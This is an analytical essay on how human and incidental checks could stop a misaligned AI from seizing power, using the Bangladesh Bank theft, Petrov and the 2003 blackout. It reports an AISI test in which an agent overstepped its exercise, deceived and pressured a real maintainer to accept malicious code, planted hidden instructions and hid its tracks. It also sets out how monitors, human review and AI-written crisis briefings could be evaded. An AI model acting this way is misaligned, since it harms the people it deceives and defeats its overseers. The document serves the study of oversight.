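On 4 February 2016, hackers who had broken into the computers of Bangladesh's central bank sent 35 payment orders, worth about $951 million, to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, where the central bank held an account. The New York Fed paid five, worth $101 million, and held the other 30. The United States later charged North Korean spies over the theft, according to Radio Free Asia's *US Charges Three North Korean Spies for Attempted Cybertheft of $1.3B Worldwide*.

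Das and Spicer, who reconstructed the Bangladesh Bank theft for Reuters, found that five of the hackers' 35 payment orders to the Fed went through automatically. The five carried valid authentication from SWIFT, the messaging network that banks use for international transfers, and the hackers had corrected a formatting error that caused their first attempt to fail. A person who knew the account might have noticed that the orders were unusual in other ways. Bangladesh Bank had sent the Fed 285 orders in the eight months to January, fewer than two per working day, and none of them were payments to individuals, while most of the hackers' 35 were.

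A coincidence stopped the rest of the payments. The hackers were sending much of the money to a Philippine bank with "Jupiter" in its address, which was also the name of an oil tanker and a shipping company under US sanctions against Iran. Sanctions screening flagged a batch of orders, and staff who reviewed them by hand became suspicious enough to hold the payments and ask Bangladesh Bank what the money was for. The word did not reliably stop payments, since it also appeared in four of the five orders that the Fed had already paid.

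The Fed told a member of Congress in a letter that these checks were "not designed to protect our customers from an unauthorised transfer" (quoted in The Daily Star's *NY Fed responds, defends its role*). They were meant to keep the Fed from paying anyone under sanctions. They helped prevent theft only incidentally, because a person who opens an order to check one thing can notice that something else is wrong with it.

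Bank staff also recovered the $20 million that had gone to Sri Lanka. The hackers had misspelled "foundation" in the name of the supposed charity receiving the money, and both Deutsche Bank, which was passing the money on, and a Sri Lankan bank asked about it. The Star's *How millions from the Bangladesh Bank heist disappeared* (2016) gives the misspelling as "fundation", while OCCRP's *Bangladesh Typo Triggers Alarm, Prevents Billion Dollar Bank Heist* gives it as "fandation". The other $81 million reached accounts in the Philippines, and most of it disappeared into casinos.

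People also missed chances to stop the theft. Fed staff sent their first questions when it was nearly four in the morning in Bangladesh, at the start of a weekend. The hackers had disabled the printer for incoming messages, and the official on duty assumed it was an ordinary fault because the printer had broken down before. When Bangladesh Bank staff understood what had happened, they emailed a Fed address that nobody monitored on Saturdays. The Daily Star reports that the hackers did not get the money out of the Philippine accounts until 9 February, so there was time to stop them, but nobody used it.

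A misaligned AI would be harder to catch this way. It would spell "foundation" correctly, and it could check every address in its orders against the public sanctions lists before sending them. It would have more trouble hiding the pattern of its orders, because taking a billion dollars from an account that sends two orders a day requires unusual activity. Software can watch for that too, perhaps better than people can. Credit card companies were already spotting unusual payments in real time in 2016, while the Fed usually reviewed its payments the next day.

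### Petrov's decision in 1983

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at the command centre for Oko, the Soviet nuclear early-warning system. The system reported that the United States had launched five missiles, according to the National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov*. His training had taught him to expect an all-out attack, so five missiles seemed too few, and he did not fully trust the system, which was still fairly new. WGBH's *Stanislav Petrov, The Man Who Saved the World, Dies at 77* (2017) recounts that he held back the warning and checked for a computer malfunction. About 23 minutes later, when the missiles should have landed, he knew the alarm had been false.

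The arms control expert Jeffrey Lewis, quoted by WGBH, says the protocols required Petrov to report the satellite warning. Nobody had given him the job of overruling it. A program that forwarded every alert above some level of confidence would have followed the protocols.

It is less certain that Petrov prevented a war. His superiors might have doubted the warning too, and another officer on the same shift might have passed it on. An engineer could also have written a rule into the software that a real attack would involve more than five missiles, but only by thinking of it in advance. Petrov thought of it in the few minutes he had, while another officer shouted at him to stay calm and do his job, according to an account held by the National Security Archive.

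Petrov's freedom to disbelieve the warning system would have been dangerous if the attack had been real. Automating such a post removes that danger, but it also removes the officer who could correctly dismiss a false alarm. Petrov could also see how weak the evidence was, but a leader who receives only a filtered summary may not be able to.

### The maintainer who refused an AI agent's code

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models before their public release. In July 2026 it gave AI agents a hacking exercise on simulated computer networks, in which they had to find a target such as a protected piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report* reports 122 runs with seven models, including 43 with Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In 10 runs, agents went outside the exercise and acted against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions,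 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol in a single run.

Most of the actions were part of one sustained attempt by a single Mythos 5 agent to insert malicious code into a real open-source project, whose software anyone can use and propose changes to. Maintainers act as a deliberate barrier by deciding which changes to accept. The agent researched the project's maintainers, invented several people and used them to pressure one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new name.

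The maintainer suspected the code and refused. A member of the public who also suspected it opened it only in a purpose-built isolated environment. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and shut everything down within about an hour. AISI found no resulting harm, but it says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, through "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier".

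AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' filters against hacking. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* rightly warns against reading 10 in 122 as a failure rate for AI products on sale. Some of the instructions also contained errors that led the agent to think it could not solve the exercise by permitted means. But in other runs it had everything it needed and still went beyond what was permitted. AISI does not know whether the agent understood that the people it was deceiving were real.

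In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She thinks that talk of rogue AI hides the human decisions behind the incident. That fairly explains why the agent was attacking anything at all, but AISI had asked it to attack a simulated network, and nobody had told it to invent people or pressure a stranger. AISI hadn't prohibited this because it assumed that a model with alignment training wouldn't need the instruction.

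An AI reviewer might have read the code more carefully than the maintainer did, and it would not have felt awkward about disappointing several apparently enthusiastic contributors. But agents in the tests also planted hidden instructions for AI coding tools to follow, an attack that does not work on a person. If changes needed approval from both a human and an AI reviewer, an attacker would have to get past both.

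### Rulers who no longer need followers

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by the research group Forethought, applies a similar argument to political power. Even a dictator needs soldiers, civil servants and a workforce, and cannot rule if enough of them refuse to cooperate. A state that relies on people therefore has many incidental barriers to tyranny. For example, tax clerks are hired to collect revenue, but a ruler soon runs out of money if they refuse to work.

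Sufficiently advanced AI would let a leader replace these people with systems loyal only to him, and after a coup he could replace even the supporters who helped him. He might not need to automate the whole army before a coup, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army hurriedly buys robot soldiers during a confrontation with a rival power, when nobody is planning a coup. The robots are trained to obey both the law and the head of state, but their training does not make clear which comes first. If the head of state later gives an illegal order, the robots may carry it out. Human soldiers face the same conflict, but each decides individually, so a general planning a coup cannot be sure how many will join. Thousands of robots with the same training might all decide the same way.

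Forethought is mainly concerned with misuse by people who want to seize power. But replacing people with AI would also leave fewer people who could block a misaligned AI, and the two dangers can combine. Forethought suggests that a leader might stage a successful coup with AI systems that only pretend to be loyal, and that the systems might then take power for themselves.

AI soldiers could in principle be a better barrier than human ones, because a robot that always refused illegal orders would have no career to protect and no family to threaten. Forethought wants developers to build in refusals to help with coups, which would make the barrier deliberate rather than incidental. These refusals might work very well against an ambitious general, but they are less dependable against a misaligned AI because they come from the same training that left it misaligned.

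All of this assumes AI far more capable than today's, as Forethought acknowledges. Current systems could not replace an army or a civil service.

### How weak checks add up

The effect of removing people depends on what replaces them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plan to seize power must pass 20 people, each with an independent 20% chance of catching it, and that one catch is enough to stop it. The plan succeeds only if all 20 miss it, and the chance of that is 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2%. The group would therefore stop the plan almost 99% of the time, even though each person would probably miss it.

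If the organisation automates 15 of the steps and adds no new checks, five people remain, and the plan's chance of success is 0.8⁵, or 33%. If it instead fills the 15 places with AI reviewers that each independently catch the plan half the time, the chance is 0.5¹⁵ × 0.8⁵, or about one in 100,000. But if the AI reviewers share the plotter's aim, they let the plan through, and the chance is again 33%.

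| Who checks the plan | Chance that it succeeds |
|---|---|
| 20 people | 1.2% |
| 5 people, with 15 automated steps that check nothing | 33% |
| 5 people and 15 independent AI reviewers | about 0.001% |
| 5 people and 15 AI reviewers that share the plotter's aim | 33% |

An organisation that buys AI reviewers won't know for certain whether it is in the third row or the fourth. Let q be the probability that all 15 share the plotter's aim. Then:

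chance of success ≈ q × 33% + (1 − q) × 0.001%

If q is 10%, the plan succeeds about 3.3% of the time, almost three times as often as against 20 people. The AI reviewers are an improvement only if q is below about 3.5%. Raising their catch rate from 50% to 90% barely changes this threshold, because it shrinks only the second term, which is already tiny. The organisation would gain much more by reducing q, for instance by using reviewers that are unlikely to share the aims of the system they check.

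The five remaining human reviewers matter most if the AI systems share a misaligned aim. If AI reviewers with that aim replaced these five people too, all the reviewers would approve the plan every time.

The calculation overstates the protection people provide, since it assumes that they judge independently. If all 20 follow the same boss, they act as one check and the plan succeeds 80% of the time. The calculation also assumes that whoever catches the plan can stop it. The Fed's staff became suspicious of payments they had already made, but their questions didn't reach anyone in Bangladesh until the Saturday.

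### How approval becomes a formality

People can also remain in a process but stop checking it properly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion without enough scrutiny. Suppose all 20 people in the example stay, but each now relies on an AI system's summary and catches the plan only 2% of the time. The plan then succeeds 67% of the time (0.98²⁰), twice as often as it would against five attentive people with no other checks.

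AI companies are a well-documented case of people withdrawing from review. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from Apollo Research (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), describes how these companies are passing their own research to AI agents. It divides the work into carrying out research, reviewing it and making decisions about it. The handoff has gone furthest in carrying out research. By November 2026, Anthropic's Claude was writing more than 90% of the code that the company added to its codebase, and OpenAI's research staff were using 5.7 workdays of agent labour for each workday of their own.

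Review of agent activity is also being automated. Anthropic's AI monitors flag about 100,000 records of agent activity a week, or one to two in every thousand, which implies a weekly total of 50 to 100 million. People read about 50 of these records, at most one in a million. OpenAI's figures imply that between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 of its coding agents' records went to a person for review.

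These numbers come from the companies' voluntary reports and cover only safety review. Anthropic's engineers presumably also look at much of the code they ask for. Anthropic's numbers apply only to its most-used internal platform. Having people read so little could still be enough if the monitors reliably pick out the 50 records that matter. But Anthropic says it has not extensively evaluated the later stages, in which AI summarises the flagged records and people review some of them. The monitors may also have the same blind spots as the agents.

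Reading a record is also a weaker safeguard than approving an action, because the agent has already acted. In an incident OpenAI disclosed in September, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person started looking at it three minutes later. It took another two and a half hours to stop the run. The New York Fed accepted the same kind of risk when it let most payments go out automatically and reviewed them the next day.

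A small review team also cannot expand quickly. Pistillo and colleagues imagine an incident that produces 5,000 flags. Reviewers reading 50 a week would need almost two years to get through them all. The company would surely assign more reviewers in an emergency, but it is unclear whether that would be enough.

The pressure to automate human steps grows as fewer of them remain. Suppose a project has five steps, each of which takes a person ten hours or an AI agent one hour. Replacing the first person cuts the total from 50 hours to 41, a saving of 18%. Replacing the last person cuts it from 14 hours to five, a saving of 64%. The last human step is therefore the most tempting to automate, even if it is also the last chance for anyone to object. Anthropic reports that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input, so removing that waiting would make them about five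 times as fast.

Companies still reserve some decisions for people. Senior staff decide whether to release a model, for example, and Anthropic is considering a rule that people must approve certain decisions, although it has not said which. The effect of such a rule would depend on what the person does before approving a decision. Pistillo and colleagues cite a recent trial in which an AI agent, secretly instructed to favour one option, advised each participant. The participants chose that option 86% of the time. Some would have chosen it anyway, so the figure doesn't measure how many people the agents persuaded. One AI company has also admitted that its teams "may accept code changes they don't fully understand".

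Some checks on agents no longer involve a person. Companies use AI classifiers to block an agent's riskiest actions, but the classifiers stop only actions that someone has defined as risky, and users can add exceptions. Monitors that block actions generally do so one at a time, so an agent can keep trying other ways to do the same thing. By contrast, a person who refuses a strange request may well ask what is going on.

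The 20% in the example is invented, and no AI company has published how often its own human reviewers catch problems. Pistillo and colleagues propose measuring this by planting flaws in agents' work and counting how many get past both the monitors and the people. American airport security already does something similar by showing fictitious weapons on the screens of staff who check luggage. Such tests probably overstate how much reviewers normally catch, because people who suspect a test pay closer attention.

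### If human review was never much good

People were often poor reviewers even before AI was involved. At the New York Fed, about ten employees processed payment requests, and they could arrive in the morning to find up to 100 waiting. Requiring a person to approve each action can even make matters worse if it convinces everyone else that someone is checking. On this view, automating approval removes a defence that was mostly nominal.

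In the example, the plan's chance of success depends heavily on how often people catch it. If each of the 20 people catches the plan only 1% of the time, it succeeds 82% of the time even without automation. Automating 15 steps with no checking then raises the figure only to 95%. AI reviewers that catch half of what they see would be well worth using, even with a considerable risk that they share the plotter's aim. A defender of human approval therefore has to show that people catch more than a very small share of dangerous plans. The evidence for this consists mostly of memorable cases, which leave out the plans that officials approved without ever learning they were dangerous.

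Human review still has some value even if people are bad at it, because their errors have different causes from an AI system's. People miss flaws in code because they are tired or don't know enough, and a misaligned AI cannot count on every tired person missing the same flaw. The findings on shared errors suggest that it could count much more on a set of AI reviewers all missing the same flaw. A person also doesn't acquire a model's unwanted aim by working with it, although the model might persuade or bribe them.

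Catch rates also depend on the task. People who review code all day will miss a lot because one bad line in a thousand is hard to spot, whereas recognizing an order to fire on a crowd takes no skill. Poor results in routine review are therefore weak evidence about how many people would refuse to take part in an open seizure of power. Forethought fears losing that refusal, and a government could lose it by automating the army even if it kept all its formal approval steps.

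But people can refuse a harmful request only if they recognise that something is wrong. The hackers in the Bangladesh case sent orders that looked wrong to anyone who read them, and the agent in AISI's tests aroused suspicion by pushing too hard. A more capable system might divide its plan into payments, deliveries and software changes that each look routine, so even attentive people checking every step might see no reason to object.

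## AI systems that filter what leaders see in a crisis

Officials can't stop an attack they don't know about, and they increasingly learn about events through software. An AI intermediary is an AI system that selects, summarises or interprets information before a person sees it, such as a tool that condenses overnight reports into a page for a minister. A misaligned AI in that position might only need the people in charge to do nothing until it was too late, and might not have to win them over.

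### Four ways to change the picture

Suppose the power fails across a region during a storm, and a minister relies on briefings that an AI writes. An engineer reports that breakers at a substation opened although nobody touched them, which suggests that an intruder is sending commands. The AI could deprive the minister of that warning in four ways:

- **Omit:** it leaves the report out.
- **Delay:** it holds the report back until the next briefing, an hour later.
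- **Reorder:** it puts the report on page nine, after 30 accounts of storm damage.
- **Reinterpret:** it describes the open breakers as a storm fault.

Only reinterpretation requires the AI to write anything false or misleading. If it omitted, delayed or reordered the report, an aide could check every sentence of the briefing and find no mistake. Honest summaries also leave things out and put some items before others, so one missing report is weak evidence of the AI's aims.

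Misleading filtering by an AI is harder to detect in a crisis. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a minister's staff can read 20 original reports an hour. On a quiet day 20 arrive each hour, so the staff can read them all and would notice any that the AI left out. In a crisis 400 arrive each hour. If the AI omits three and the staff check 20 originals at random, the chance that they read at least one of the three is about 14%. They may not check at all, because the minister wants an answer immediately.

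Delay also matters more when decisions can't wait. A report that arrives an hour late is usually just a nuisance, but during an attack the minister may already have sent the repair crews to the wrong place. Reordering and reinterpreting reports also work better in a crisis, because a busy minister may read only the first page and nobody has time to call the engineer and ask what a report meant.

### The alarms that failed in Ohio

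Software kept the people in charge from seeing a crisis long before AI could write briefings. On 14 August 2003, a blackout hit an area of the north-eastern United States and Canada where an estimated 50 million people lived. It began in Ohio, in the part of the grid run by FirstEnergy. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) reconstructs what FirstEnergy's operators could see.

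Shortly after 14:14, the alarm program in the operators' control room stalled. The rest of the system kept collecting accurate measurements and sending them to neighbouring companies, but the operators relied on alarms to know which measurements needed attention. They got no warning that the alarms had stopped. By 14:54 the server that ran the alarms and its backup had failed. Screens that normally refreshed within three seconds sometimes took 59 seconds. Some paper charts kept scrolling while the pens drew the last valid reading as a flat line, so they showed false readings, as in the Stuxnet attack, but by accident.

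The failing servers automatically paged FirstEnergy's IT staff, who restarted the main one at 15:08 and believed they had fixed it. They didn't tell the operators about the failure or ask whether the alarms were working. An operator reported the problem to the IT staff at 15:42, about 88 minutes after the last valid alarm. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), a report by the organisation that oversaw the grid's reliability, puts the gap at more than 90 minutes. By 15:42, three major power lines had touched overgrown trees and shut down.

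People outside the control room had been phoning in clues for more than an hour:

| Time | Caller | What the caller reported | How FirstEnergy's operators took it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:32 | AEP, a neighbouring utility | A line the two companies shared had briefly shut off | They had seen nothing and did not pursue it |
| 15:19 | AEP again | Equipment at its end had confirmed the event | They had no alarm, so they saw no problem |
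| From 15:35 | Two power plants and another FirstEnergy control centre | Voltage spikes and other signs of a fault | It was probably "somebody else's problem" |
| 15:45 | A tree-trimming crew | A power line had hit a tree | The crew named the wrong line, which still seemed to be carrying power |
| 15:56 | PJM, a regional grid coordinator | Another major line was dangerously overloaded | "AEP must have lost some major stuff" |

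The operators trusted their screens over the callers, when they should have used the calls to check whether the screens were right. They also rarely told each other what they had heard. AEP had the right information, but at 15:20 it decided to treat its own evidence as a "fluke".

MISO, the regional coordinator overseeing FirstEnergy, should have been an independent check. But the tool it used to predict overloads was effectively out of service from 12:15 to 16:04. An analyst had switched off its automatic runs to fix a fault and forgot to switch them back on before going to lunch.

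The Task Force calculated that FirstEnergy could have prevented the wider blackout by cutting off 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron, about an eighth of its total load. The company had until 16:05:57, when a fourth major line failed. After that, the collapse spread across the region in about six minutes.

FirstEnergy's alarms stopped completely, so an operator could have worked out what was wrong by asking why none had come in since 14:14. A misaligned AI could instead keep passing on routine alarms and hold back only the important ones, so that operators would see a busy screen and have no reason to doubt it.

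### Software between the battlefield and the commander

Armed forces now use software to select what information reaches a commander. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes the American Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sources and helps identify targets. US Central Command reportedly used it extensively in the war against Iran. It gave senior commanders information for their decisions within minutes, instead of the hours or days this used to take.

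Maven also reduces the number of people who handle the information. Before 2026, 20 people in a US Army corps used it to match an Iraq War targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 support staff. Those staff were slower and made mistakes, but each was an incidental barrier, in the terms used earlier, and many of them presumably saw raw information that a commander now sees only after software has processed it.

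Kahn and colleagues also list Ukraine's Delta, which combines data from battlefield sensors, and the Israeli systems Gospel and Lavender, which helped generate targets in Gaza. They add that most military decision-support systems are still in development. These examples show that armed forces will rely on software to select information during a war, when mistakes do the most harm. However, none of these systems is a general-purpose model that writes a government's briefings, and Maven's speed is not evidence that it misleads anyone.

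Officers might be harder to mislead than other people. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues asked 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point to identify a target in an imaginary scenario. Each cadet could change their answer after getting advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst. The cadets trusted the algorithm more appropriately than 702 members of the public of similar age and education did, which suggests that training may help.

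But the cadets were answering a survey that took about 12 minutes, and they earned course credit just for finishing it. Kahn and colleagues call their findings limited. They also cite research in which people over-relied on an automated system more often when it was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A misaligned AI waiting for the right time to mislead officers would be consistently accurate for years, so they would have learned to trust it by then.

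### How far AI can shift a person's view

People often don't notice that an AI is slanting what they read. For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others saw suggestions from GPT-3, an early language model, which the researchers had secretly set to argue for one side.

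People whose assistant favoured social media were twice as likely to argue for it in their posts. In a survey afterwards, 45% of them said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. Only 30% of people said the assistant's suggestions were unbalanced when it argued against their own view, and 10% said so when it agreed with them.

The assistant had a larger effect on the writing of people who wrote quickly. On a scale from −1 (bad for society) to 1 (good), it moved the posts of people who wrote for less than 160 seconds by 0.38 on average, compared with 0.20 for people who took four to six minutes. Some of the fast writers probably accepted suggestions to finish sooner, but an official with a briefing to approve might do the same.

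Telling people about the bias may not protect them. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, a follow-up with 2,582 participants, covered topics including the death penalty and voting rights for felons. Its lead author, Sterling Williams-Ceci, says in Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* that neither warning people beforehand nor debriefing them afterwards reduced the shift in attitudes.

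An AI can influence its reader more if it can also talk with them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, people rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who picked the topics, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, and AI moved it by 4.6 points more. Of the people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human.

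In the fourth experiment, people could give some or all of a £1 bonus to charity. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, but only about 12 when Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to messages as short and slow as the debaters'. Under that limit, its lead over debaters with extra coaching disappeared. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

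A minister could therefore reduce an AI's persuasive power by insisting on short briefings. But a shorter briefing has to leave out more, so the minister would be less protected against omission.

These experiments tested ordinary people's opinions on policy, and an official who knows a subject well is probably harder to persuade. AI's lead over the human persuaders was somewhat smaller among people who already knew more about the issue. The average shift in opinion also fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 by the time the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later. That fading matters in an election campaign, but it would not help a minister who has an hour to decide whether to disconnect part of the grid.

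AI can also distort information by accident. For the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged four AI assistants' answers to questions about the news. According to The Sofia Globe's *Study: AI assistants misrepresent news content 45% of the time*, 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem. Of all the answers, 31% had significant problems with sources, such as missing or misleading attributions, and 20% contained major inaccuracies.

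The assistants were already improving. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, 51% of answers in the BBC's earlier test had significant problems, and the comparable figure in the new test was 37%. Today's models probably do better. But as long as such errors are common, a misaligned AI can more easily hide deliberate distortions, because an official who notices one will probably assume it is another mistake.

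### An attack that several ministries see through one model

Suppose a misaligned AI is shutting down a country's power grid region by region during a storm. The energy, interior and defence ministries each get briefings from a different company, but all three companies use the same misaligned model. Of the 400 reports that arrive in the first hour, three describe breakers that opened by themselves. The briefings omit those three reports and attribute all the outages to the storm.

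Suppose the energy minister calls the interior minister to compare their briefings, and the same model wrote both and made the same error in each. The briefings agree, so both ministers become more confident in them. Their usual habit of checking with a colleague has made this correlated failure worse.

**An independent phone line** would let engineers reach a ministry without going through the AI, but only if somebody believes them. Suppose an official thinks there is a 1% chance that the briefing is missing an attack. Suppose also that an engineer has a 90% chance of ringing with an alarming report if there is an attack, and a 5% chance if there isn't, because engineers sometimes misread a fault. Each call then multiplies the odds of an attack by 18 (90 ÷ 5):

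odds after n independent calls = starting odds × 18ⁿ

| Calls the official knows about | Chance of an attack, starting from 1% | Chance of an attack, starting from 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 2% |
| 2 | 77% | 24% |
| 3 | 98% | 85% |

If three engineers each call a different ministry, each ministry puts the chance at 15% and may decide to wait. If the ministries pool the calls, they can be almost certain. FirstEnergy's operators similarly heard several warnings but seldom shared them. The last column shows how an official might reason after years of excellent briefings, when one call barely changes their estimate.

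The formula assumes that the calls are genuine and independent. A misaligned AI that can imitate voices could also call the ministry and say that all is well. The line would work better if the people at each end knew each other and could ask something an impostor wouldn't know.

**A second model** could compare the briefing with the 400 original reports and notice that three had disappeared. It would need the originals, because if it only checked the briefing for false statements, it might correct the claim about the storm but would miss the omissions. It would also have to differ enough from the first model not to share its blind spots or aims, and models from different developers often make the same mistakes. If the attacker could alter the reports before either model received them, both would be wrong. Otherwise, a disagreement between the models would at least show the minister which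 three reports to read, which would take only a minute or two.

**A human observer on site** could look at the breakers and see whether a storm had damaged them. This is the best protection against false data, because the observer doesn't rely on the data. But one person can watch only one place and can misreport what happened there, as the tree-trimming crew in Ohio did. The observer also needs a way to send the report.

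Another safeguard would be for an observer or engineer to call the ministry at fixed times, whether or not anything was wrong, so that the ministry would notice a missed call. In Ohio, nobody had arranged for the alarm program to send a regular signal that it was working, so the operators took its silence to mean that all was well.

### Whether leaders have too many sources to fool

A minister also has aides, a television, a personal phone, contacts in foreign governments and political rivals eager to announce that something is wrong. An AI that writes briefings controls none of these. It also could not hide a blackout from the people who lost power. According to The Sofia Globe, only 7% of people who got news online in 2025 used AI assistants for it, so most of the public's information did not yet pass through them.

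This is a good reason to doubt that filtering alone could hide a takeover for long, but it is less reassuring about the first few hours. FirstEnergy's operators also had many channels, and several of them carried accurate information, but the operators trusted the one that had failed. A misaligned AI might also need to hide only the cause of a blackout. Everyone would know that the power was out, but the ministries would spend the first two hours organising storm repairs and leave the attacker connected to the grid.

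Having several channels can also mislead leaders if those channels depend on the same model. An aide who asks an AI assistant to summarise the news and a foreign official who relies on an AI briefing may each seem to confirm what the minister has read, but they count as separate sources only if they could have disagreed.

### Whether AI would tell leaders more than their staff do

Human staff also omit, delay, reorder and reinterpret information. They may soften bad news to protect their careers, or not realise it matters to someone else. At FirstEnergy, the IT staff knew the servers had failed, and different operators knew about different phone calls. A well-designed AI that could read the pager messages and hear the calls would probably have connected this information well before 15:42.

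Kahn and colleagues give a deadlier example. In 1988 the combat system of the American warship USS Vincennes correctly identified an aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and shot the airliner down. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) gives the general argument for AI advice, that models can take in more data than people, process it faster and come up with ideas without human bias or emotion.

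But models have had biases too. The same paper describes an experiment in which five models played countries in a simulated 14-day crisis. All were prone to sudden escalation, which could include using nuclear weapons. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) cites another study, from 2024, in which models acted more aggressively than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Both experiments used models that are now old, and they tested the models' decisions rather than their ability to report what has happened.

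An AI that briefs leaders may flatter them. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes a study in which 11 models agreed with users' positions nearly 50% more often than people did. Participants trusted the flattering answers more and often called such models "objective" or "fair". A minister who replaces timid advisers with an AI may therefore keep hearing welcome news and trust it more.

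Developers can probably reduce flattery, and an aligned AI could well give leaders a more accurate picture than their staff do. That would help defend against a takeover, because leaders who learn of an attack sooner can stop more of it. But after five years of accurate briefings, a ministry will find it hard to justify paying 20 people to read the raw reports, even though they would be the most likely to notice if the briefings became misleading.

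## Robots, vehicles and grid equipment under software control

A misaligned AI needs either people or actuators to affect anything outside its computers. Even if it misled every minister in a country, it could still be unable to replace a burnt-out transformer. An actuator is a device that turns a software command into a physical effect, such as the motor that opens a valve or the electronics that steer a car.

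### Why an AI needs actuators or helpers

Today an AI could get physical work done more easily through people than through machines. If it had money, it could hire people in cities where it has no machines. Many people also take instructions from software already, as a commenter pointed out on Understanding AI, a newsletter by the journalist Timothy B. Lee. Warehouse staff pack the items listed on a screen, and drivers follow the route on their phones. An AI that took over that software could misdirect them without persuading anyone.

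Lee doubts that an AI could get very far by hiring people. He imagines an AI that has a trillion dollars and the labour of a million remote workers and tries to build an army. It would need permits for its factories, and local officials would want to meet the chief executive. The workers would eventually realise what they were making, and some would tell the government.

Actuators carry out commands without the suspicion a person might have, but most of them can do very little. A lift motor is strong, but it can only raise and lower one lift. An actuator's value to a misaligned AI depends on its reach, strength, dexterity (whether it can handle objects of different shapes) and mobility, as well as how many there are and whether they accept new instructions over a network. If a manufacturer can update its machines remotely, an intruder who breaks into the manufacturer's systems may be able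 to reach all of its machines.

### How many machines there are, and who commands them

Factories had 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025, more than double the number seven years earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). Companies installed over 600,000 robots in 2025, 59% of them in China, and the federation expects annual installations to reach 806,000 in 2029. The International Federation of Robotics (2026) also counted almost 250,000 professional service robots shipped in 2025, including 117,000 for transport and logistics.

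Humanoid robots are far rarer, and counts of them vary. Counterpoint Research put worldwide shipments in the first half of 2026 at just over 22,000, according to The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026). WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) gives another research firm's figure of about 19,100. But Liao (2026), in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*, reports that the head of a Chinese industry body claimed more than 40,000 from China alone.

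Different definitions of "humanoid" may explain part of the gap. Unitree, a Chinese maker, objects to a rival counting wheeled robots with a human-like torso as humanoids. The federation includes robots without legs but excludes consumer and military models, and it counted only about 7,000 humanoids sold in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*.

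Few of these robots do physical work that a takeover would need. El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026) reports Counterpoint's breakdown, in which 33.6% went into entertainment, 27% into research and producing training data, and 19% into guiding visitors in public places. Manufacturing took 12.8% and logistics 4.9%, together about 3,900 robots. The firm behind the 19,100 figure says that over 70% went to "industrial and commercial" uses, but that category might well include robots that greet shoppers.

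Waymo had roughly 4,000 driverless cars in October 2026. It reportedly wants 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). Many more cars have human drivers but can be updated remotely by their makers. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States and sent them the fix over the air. The US Federal Aviation Administration had roughly 800,000 drones on its register in 2025.

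Solar inverters are actuators too. They convert the current from solar panels into the alternating current the grid uses, and many connect to an online service run by their maker. The European Solar Manufacturing Council, whose members compete with Chinese firms, estimated in 2025 that Chinese-made inverters handled more than 200 gigawatts of Europe's solar capacity.

| Machine | Who can normally send it commands | What limits its use in a takeover |
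|---|---|---|
| Industrial robot | The factory's control system and engineers, and sometimes the maker through a service connection | It usually stays in one place and does one job |
| Humanoid robot | Its owner, a remote operator on some models, and often the maker through updates | There are few, and they have poor hands |
| Civilian drone | Its pilot or flight software, and often the maker through updates | Most carry little and soon need recharging |
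| Driverless taxi | The operating company's software and remote staff | It can carry or obstruct things but can't load itself |
| Remotely updated car | The driver, and the maker through updates | A person is usually at the wheel |
| Networked inverter | Its owner, its installer and the maker's online service | It can only change the flow of electricity |

In most rows of the table, one company can reach many machines. The 5 million industrial robots are the largest group of true robots listed, but they are probably among the least useful to a misaligned AI because most of them couldn't leave the building.

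### RAND's "one software update away"

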